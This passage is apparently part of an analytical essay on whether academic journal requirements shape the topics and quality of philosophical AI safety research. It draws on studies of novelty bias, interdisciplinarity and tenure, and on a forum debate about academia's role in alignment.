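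Journal publication also led to a public exchange with another philosopher. In 2024 Inchul Yum argued in *Philosophy and Technology* that if language agents are easy to align, terrorists and rogue states will more easily build AI systems that serve their purposes. Kirk-Giannini replied in the same journal that the original paper had discussed only disasters in which people lose control of AI. Forum readers had responded much sooner, but Yum's reply is a scholarly article that philosophers can cite and that gives its author credit.

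This comparison mainly tests what happened to an already finished paper. The forum version had an abstract, numbered sections and a bibliography, and the professional philosophers who wrote it may have planned to send it to a journal. If the journal requirement affected their choice of topic or style, it would have done so before the forum post, so the effect would be present in both versions.

### Risk, novelty and interdisciplinary work in other fields

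Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied how biomedical scientists choose between safe and risky work. They checked more than six million abstracts published between 1934 and 2008 for connections between chemicals that earlier research had not connected. More than 60% of the papers made no new connection. Innovative papers were more likely to become highly cited, but this reward did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish.

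The same reasoning could apply to an untenured philosopher. She may spend a year on an unusual paper that no journal accepts, and recognition ten years later would come too late for her tenure decision. But the study's numbers do not apply to philosophy, which has no equivalent of a new link between two chemicals, and where a failed argument usually costs less than a failed laboratory project. Foster and colleagues also observed only published papers, so they had to infer the risk of failure. Their study supports the idea that career pressure discourages risky questions, but it does not measure how many questions philosophers of AI abandon for this reason.

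Recognition may also come slowly when the risk pays off. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied research articles published in 2001 across every field in the Web of Science, a large citation database. They measured novelty by whether an article cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, giving more weight to pairs that were less closely related. About 11% of articles cited any new pair, and the top 1% counted as highly novel. Highly novel articles were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% over fifteen years, but less likely in the first few years. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors.

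This pattern would hurt researchers in fields that rely heavily on journal prestige, especially economists who need top-five articles within six years. It is less relevant to philosophy, where departments also use outside letters and often don't publish a list of required journals. The measure also fits AI safety poorly because it assesses pairs of cited journals, and the article on language agents has only one research journal among its thirty references.

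Journal rankings can disadvantage interdisciplinary work even when it is well cited. Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2012), in *How Journal Rankings Can Suppress Interdisciplinary Research*, compared three British research units in innovation studies with three leading business schools. The innovation units were more interdisciplinary but performed worse on a journal ranking that business schools used. Its top-ranked journals covered a narrower range of disciplines than the lower-ranked ones. Citation measures adjusted for differences between fields did not show the same disadvantage.

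The comparison covers only six organizations, so other differences between them could partly explain the result. The result probably applies best where a discipline uses its own list, as Italian assessments have done with class A journals. Poland's list rewards ICML papers generously, which shows that a ranking does not have to discourage work with computer scientists and that the people who decide what goes on it can change its effect.

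*Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2017) gives the best evidence on how working across disciplines affects scientists' publishing. The study followed almost 900 scientists at American university research centres and their 32,000 articles, measuring how many disciplines the scientists drew on and how different those disciplines were. Scientists whose work was more interdisciplinary published fewer papers but received more citations. Leahey and colleagues suggest that learning another field and coordinating with its members takes time, and that interdisciplinary papers may have more trouble in review.

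The scientists in the study already worked at centres that encouraged collaboration, so a philosopher working alone might lose more output than they did. But much of that loss would occur without any journal requirement, since she would have to learn some machine learning anyway. The requirement determines how much the loss matters to her career. At a department that asks for eight publications, writing only six can be decisive, even if people cite those six more often.

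### The dispute over academic publishing

Supporters of academic publishing think it makes research more concrete. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues for more peer-reviewed papers on the grounds that the need to publish forces researchers to define a problem and solve it, and that universities provide mentors who can teach them how. The post also suggests that good scientists avoid AI safety because its problems are too vague. Its author admitted in the comments that researchers would sometimes aim for whatever is easy to publish, but thought the field would still do better than it does now, when it can barely measure its progress.

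One commenter, Simon, objected that publishing makes researchers work on current machine learning systems and quick subproblems, so they neglect the central difficulties of alignment, which he thinks will require a few major breakthroughs. He could imagine universities solving alignment in a hundred years, but thought the world had about ten. Another commenter, Steven, accepted that some projects suit universities very well and others very badly. He pointed out that people can't simply choose well-defined problems, because they are still trying to find out what the right problems are.

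Much depends on whether researchers can divide alignment into parts small enough for a paper that still help with the whole problem. The post's author thought that general researchers often know when to stop simplifying. Lukas, a third commenter, doubted this for a field without agreed methods, where anyone who could simplify the problem correctly might already have solved the hardest part. He also worried that solving an oversimplified problem would make alignment look easier than it is. The fellowship provides some evidence for the more optimistic view, since the shutdown problem is both important to the field and narrow enough for a philosophy article. But philosophers may have chosen that problem because it was unusually easy to separate from the rest of alignment.

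The participants argued mainly about machine learning, where "publishing" usually means a conference paper. They disagreed, for example, about whether interpretability had advanced more inside or outside universities. Steven cited work by Chris Olah and his collaborators at AI companies, while the post's author cited SHAP and LIME, two academic methods for explaining a model's outputs. Researchers presented both methods at conferences, so even if these examples settled the disagreement, they would not show that journals help.

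Simon's complaint about current systems does not apply well to philosophy, where journals rarely ask for experiments. His complaint about quick subproblems is more serious for a philosopher. A referee can more easily check whether one premise of a famous argument is ambiguous than whether the author has found a new way to think about AI risk, so the modest paper may be the safer choice.

The claim that peer review connects authors with existing scholarship has better support. *Transformer* reports that researchers in natural language processing complain of newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, who avoid mainstream academic venues and rediscover existing methods. A suitable referee could point them to the earlier work. Philosophers run the opposite risk, because a referee who has never read the Alignment Forum may accept a paper that repeats an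 old forum argument. Choosing referees from both groups would address both problems, but a general philosophy journal may find this hard to do. Two former fellows have tried to connect the two literatures. "Artificial Intelligence" (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reviews approaches to AI safety for *Philosophy Compass*, which publishes surveys of current research.

Researchers who avoid academic venues often have more ordinary reasons than fear of distorting their work. In a 2023 forum post discussed by Transformer, David Krueger listed the reasons he had heard from researchers outside universities: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. These reasons also concern machine learning, and the second hardly applies to a philosopher, who normally learns to write for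 journals during her doctorate.

Researchers who leave academia still face pressure over their choice of topic. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked research for unflattering implications, which affected what projects people were willing to begin. Donors also have influence. Hendrycks attributes the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The question for AI safety is therefore whether journals distort research more than companies and donors do. A philosopher who writes for referees may choose a smaller question than she would like, but referees have less reason than a company to suppress an embarrassing answer.

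### Whether the authors would have written the same papers anyway

The fellows chose to apply for a programme in conceptual AI safety, and the Center selected them from the applicants. Many were already trained in decision theory, ethics or the philosophy of language, so they would probably have used the same methods even if tenure had not been a concern. Career pressures also differed among the fellows, since Goldstein was an associate professor in 2023, Kirk-Giannini was an assistant professor, and others were doctoral students or postdocs. The journal requirement should have mattered most to those without permanent posts, but thirteen papers are too few to show whether it did.

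Several things may have led to the paper on language agents. The Center paid for the research and wanted its fellows to publish, the essay contest supplied a question about the probability of catastrophe, and both authors had academic careers. If the journal requirement had ended in January 2023, the contest and the Center's aims might still have led to much the same paper, though perhaps without the passage about the seabed.

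A stronger test would follow the same people before and after the pressure changes. *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, 2018) did this for academics who worked in the top 50 economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. If the need for tenure had held back their most ambitious ideas, we would expect them to publish more very highly cited papers after getting it. Instead, the number of papers and the share that became very highly cited peaked around tenure and then fell for about a decade, while the number of poorly cited papers rose.

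This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that researchers return to bold questions once they no longer need articles. It is not decisive, because these economists had succeeded under pressure to publish and may have kept the habits they formed then. Researchers also get older and take on more administrative duties after tenure. Citations measure a paper's success with other economists, so the study might miss someone who gave up prestigious topics to work on a neglected risk.

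No comparable study exists for philosophers of AI safety, but one could compare what the fellows wrote before and after they received permanent posts or left universities. The requirement did not confine them to journals in 2023, since in a few months they also wrote forum drafts, opinion pieces and a blog post. But they had stipends and a programme built around this work. A philosopher with a full teaching load and no grant might have had time to write only one kind of piece, and would have had more reason to choose the journal article.
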